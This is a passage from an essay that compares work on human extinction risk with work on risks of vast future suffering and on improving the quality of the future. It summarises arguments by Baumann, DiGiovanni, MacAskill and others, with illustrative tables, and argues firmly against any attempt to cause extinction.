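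People might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that this could outweigh all the suffering people would create, assuming future people put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into directly opposed ones. DiGiovanni thought 10 times was the most one could reasonably assume, and that change alone reversed the result. An estimate this sensitive to one assumption gives little reason for either hope or fear.

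AI is the most important case, accounting for more than half of Ord's estimate of total risk. An AI that killed everyone would probably settle space itself, so preventing that kind of extinction affects who settles space rather than whether anyone does. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that almost every moral view would favour people over an AI with arbitrary goals, and that even someone very focused on suffering should want to stop such an AI. DiGiovanni very tentatively guesses that the AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. It is therefore unclear whether someone focused on suffering should treat extinction by AI the same way as extinction by asteroid.

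### Why suffering-focused writers don't want to cause extinction

DiGiovanni's critique firmly rejects the idea that people who think human survival is bad in expectation should try to end humanity, and recommends that they work to reduce suffering instead. Working on a problem other than extinction is very different from trying to kill eight billion people, which nearly every moral tradition forbids. No moral tradition requires everyone to work on preventing extinction.

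People who judge actions only by their results also have strong reasons not to threaten humanity's survival. Most people care a great deal about humanity's future, and the small minority who want above all to prevent suffering need their help to get protections for animals, safer AI and laws on digital minds. If this minority became known as a threat to everyone's lives, they would lose that help and discredit concern about suffering. They have much more to gain from compromise, since people who want a big future mostly don't want it to contain torture, and can often prevent it without giving up much of what they want.

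An attempt to cause extinction would also probably make things worse by their own standards. Killing every human is very hard, so the attempt would probably end in a disaster with survivors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such a disaster to leave a more violent world with worse values, in which countries might race to build dangerous AI, and these conditions make vast suffering more likely.

Moral uncertainty is another reason for pessimists to show restraint. Anyone who has changed their mind about ethics should allow for doing so again, and nobody can undo extinction. DiGiovanni points out that people who now weigh happiness and suffering equally should also allow for being wrong, which makes preventing extinction look somewhat less valuable to them.

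Finally, other people's aims matter in their own right. Billions of people have children, and plans and traditions they want to continue. A person with unusual values can try to persuade them, but has no right to decide for all of them that their future isn't worth having.

### Which threat should come first?

The invented example also allows a rough comparison of the two priorities. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. One project cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Another cuts the chance of the terrible future, if humanity survives, from 1% to 0.9%, and shifts that 0.1 percentage point to a future of zero value.

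| Weight on suffering | Value of survival | Benefit of cutting extinction risk | Benefit of cutting the chance of the terrible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 20 | −110 | −1.1 | 18 |

People who disagree completely about extinction all benefit from work to prevent the terrible future. As that work progresses, survival becomes more attractive and the two causes conflict less. Someone who gives suffering 12 times the weight of happiness would value survival at −30. If the chance of the terrible future fell to 0.5%, the same person would value survival at +30 and would have a reason to help prevent extinction.

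The table doesn't settle which project to fund, because nobody knows what either cut would cost. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) writes that putting s-risks first requires caring about the long-term future, giving priority to preventing suffering, and thinking that the best way to do this is to prevent the very worst outcomes. He treats each of these as a matter of degree.

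Baumann accepts that the worst futures could dominate expected suffering even if they are unlikely, but worries that this reasoning comes close to Pascal's mugging. He isn't sure how much expected suffering lies in the very worst futures rather than in moderately bad ones, and supports only a moderate focus on the worst. He also warns that intuition misleads us, because reducing suffering from 10 units to 0 feels like a bigger achievement than reducing it from 100 to 90, although both prevent the same amount.

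**Neglectedness.** Far more people work on preventing extinction than on s-risks, and governments have selfish reasons to prevent extinction. But Baumann points out that we should also count the people who will work on a problem later. Many people will try to stop a future that would be bad for nearly everyone, but perhaps very few will try to stop one that would be bad only for animals or digital minds, so extra work now seems most likely to fill a gap there.

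Preventing extinction seems more **tractable** than preventing s-risks. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that researchers can name specific extinction risks this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them, and that success would matter for millions of years. Work on s-risks is more abstract, gives little feedback, and may depend on decisions that future people will be better placed to make. If the future is very long, the many decisions made later will also dilute the effect of ours. Baumann suggests, as a compromise, aiming to leave civilisation in a good state one or two centuries from now.

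Baumann finds the case for prioritising s-risks moderately convincing, and concludes that more work on them would be valuable, though not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. That seems about right for someone with moderate views. A person who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and thinks terrible futures are very rare, has good reason to put preventing extinction first. Giving suffering more weight, or thinking terrible futures more likely, shifts the priority to s-risks quite quickly. But putting s-risks first is useful only if there are worthwhile projects to work on, and a lack of proven ones may currently be a bigger obstacle than funding.

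### What would help with both?

Some projects help with only one of the two threats, but several of the most important help with both.

| Work | Effect on extinction risk | Effect on the risk of vast suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dangerous asteroids | Lowers it slightly | Almost none |
| Vaccines and monitoring for new diseases | Lowers it | Small, mainly by preventing a collapse that could leave worse values |
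| Surrogate goals and fail-safes for AI | Small | Lowers it, if they work |
| Legal protection for digital minds | Small | Lowers it |
| Keeping cruel people out of power | Probably lowers it | Lowers it |
| Preventing war between great powers | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Keeping AI under responsible control | Lowers it | Lowers it, depending on who is in control |

A war between great powers could kill billions directly. It could also push governments to deploy AI before they understood it, and give them reasons to use threats and cruelty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think promoting peace and coordination may be among the most promising ways to improve the future on almost any view. They estimate that preventing disasters humanity would recover from still has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction, because such disasters are much more likely. DiGiovanni disagrees with them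 about extinction but also considers it promising to prevent the disasters most likely to damage cooperation.

The overlap is partly an accident of how people work on these problems. In a *Discussion Thread* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Wildeford observed that much ordinary policy work on catastrophes covers many kinds of threat, because it is so hard to kill everyone. But if you want peace most, it probably makes sense to work on it directly, a point DiGiovanni makes against people who defend their work on extinction by listing its side effects.

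Control of AI is the harder case. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants won't wipe out humanity against the owner's wishes, which removes one route to extinction. But a dictator could use such an AI to make a cruel regime permanent. So AI safety research helps prevent both extinction and large-scale suffering only if someone also prevents a few people from gaining unchecked power. *Why I am probably not a longtermist* expresses doubt that civilisation could last a very long time without at least a mild form of totalitarianism. A commenter replied that, if so, fighting totalitarianism becomes especially important.

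### Could a painless future still be a failure?

Forethought's essays argue that even if humanity survives and nobody suffers, we could still lose most of what the future might have offered. In the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill gives an example, with numbers close to his own views, in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future if it survives is only 10% as good as the best one we could realistically achieve.

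Making survival certain would then add 20% × 10%, or 2%, of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Even raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best would add as much as making survival certain.

These figures compare the sizes of two problems but don't show that people can solve either. People working to reduce extinction risk have a fairly clear idea of what success means, but nobody knows what the best future looks like. MacAskill thinks this is the strongest objection to his argument, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in importance.

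*No Easy Eutopia* describes how a lovely future could fall far short of the best one through mistakes that wouldn't be obvious to the people making them. Its example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who live in peace, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds. On the total view, staying so small would waste almost all the possible value, since a settled galaxy could hold billions of times as many happy lives. The inhabitants might also own digital minds that enjoy their work, which could be wrong in the same way as owning a contented slave. Or they might fill the universe with blissful machines that have no friendships or knowledge, and discover too late that those things mattered.

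Even if very few possible futures are good, reaching one may not be hard if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that can fly, but planes are common because engineers set out to build them. Reaching a good future may likewise depend on whether enough people are trying to find out what it would be.

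In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects with a hypothetical case in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A world government would lower this century's risk of such an attack from 1% to 0%, but its permanent authoritarian rules would make the future 5% worse. Maxipok favours the world government, even though this gives up 5% of the future's value to remove a 1% chance of losing all of it.

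Maxipok would be sensible if nearly every future were either close to the best or close to worthless, because then only the probability of a near-best future would matter. The article argues that futures are more likely to vary by degrees. For example, different groups might divide up space, with some using their shares well and others badly. According to the article, some kind of lock-in this century is also at least as likely as extinction. If so, decisions about who controls advanced AI, who owns space and what rights digital minds have could matter for as long as civilisation lasts.

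*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the basic argument surprisingly robust but doubts that anyone can predict the effects of such decisions. For example, a space treaty signed now might prevent a much better one that superintelligent AI could help people write later. Longtermists face the same difficulty with s-risks, but it is worse here because people agree less about what makes a future good than about what agony is.

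There is also a problem with calling a happy world a failure. Forethought measures value by the gambles we ought to accept. By that measure, if a common-sense utopia is worth a tenth of the best future, we should give it up for an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction, which very few people would do. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who co-wrote the series, warned against thinking of a future worth a tiny fraction of the best as barren or hollow. Our own world with all the pain removed might be such a future.

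For someone whose main concern is suffering, that world would already be close to ideal. Filling the galaxies with even happier people would add little and create many more chances for something to go horribly wrong.
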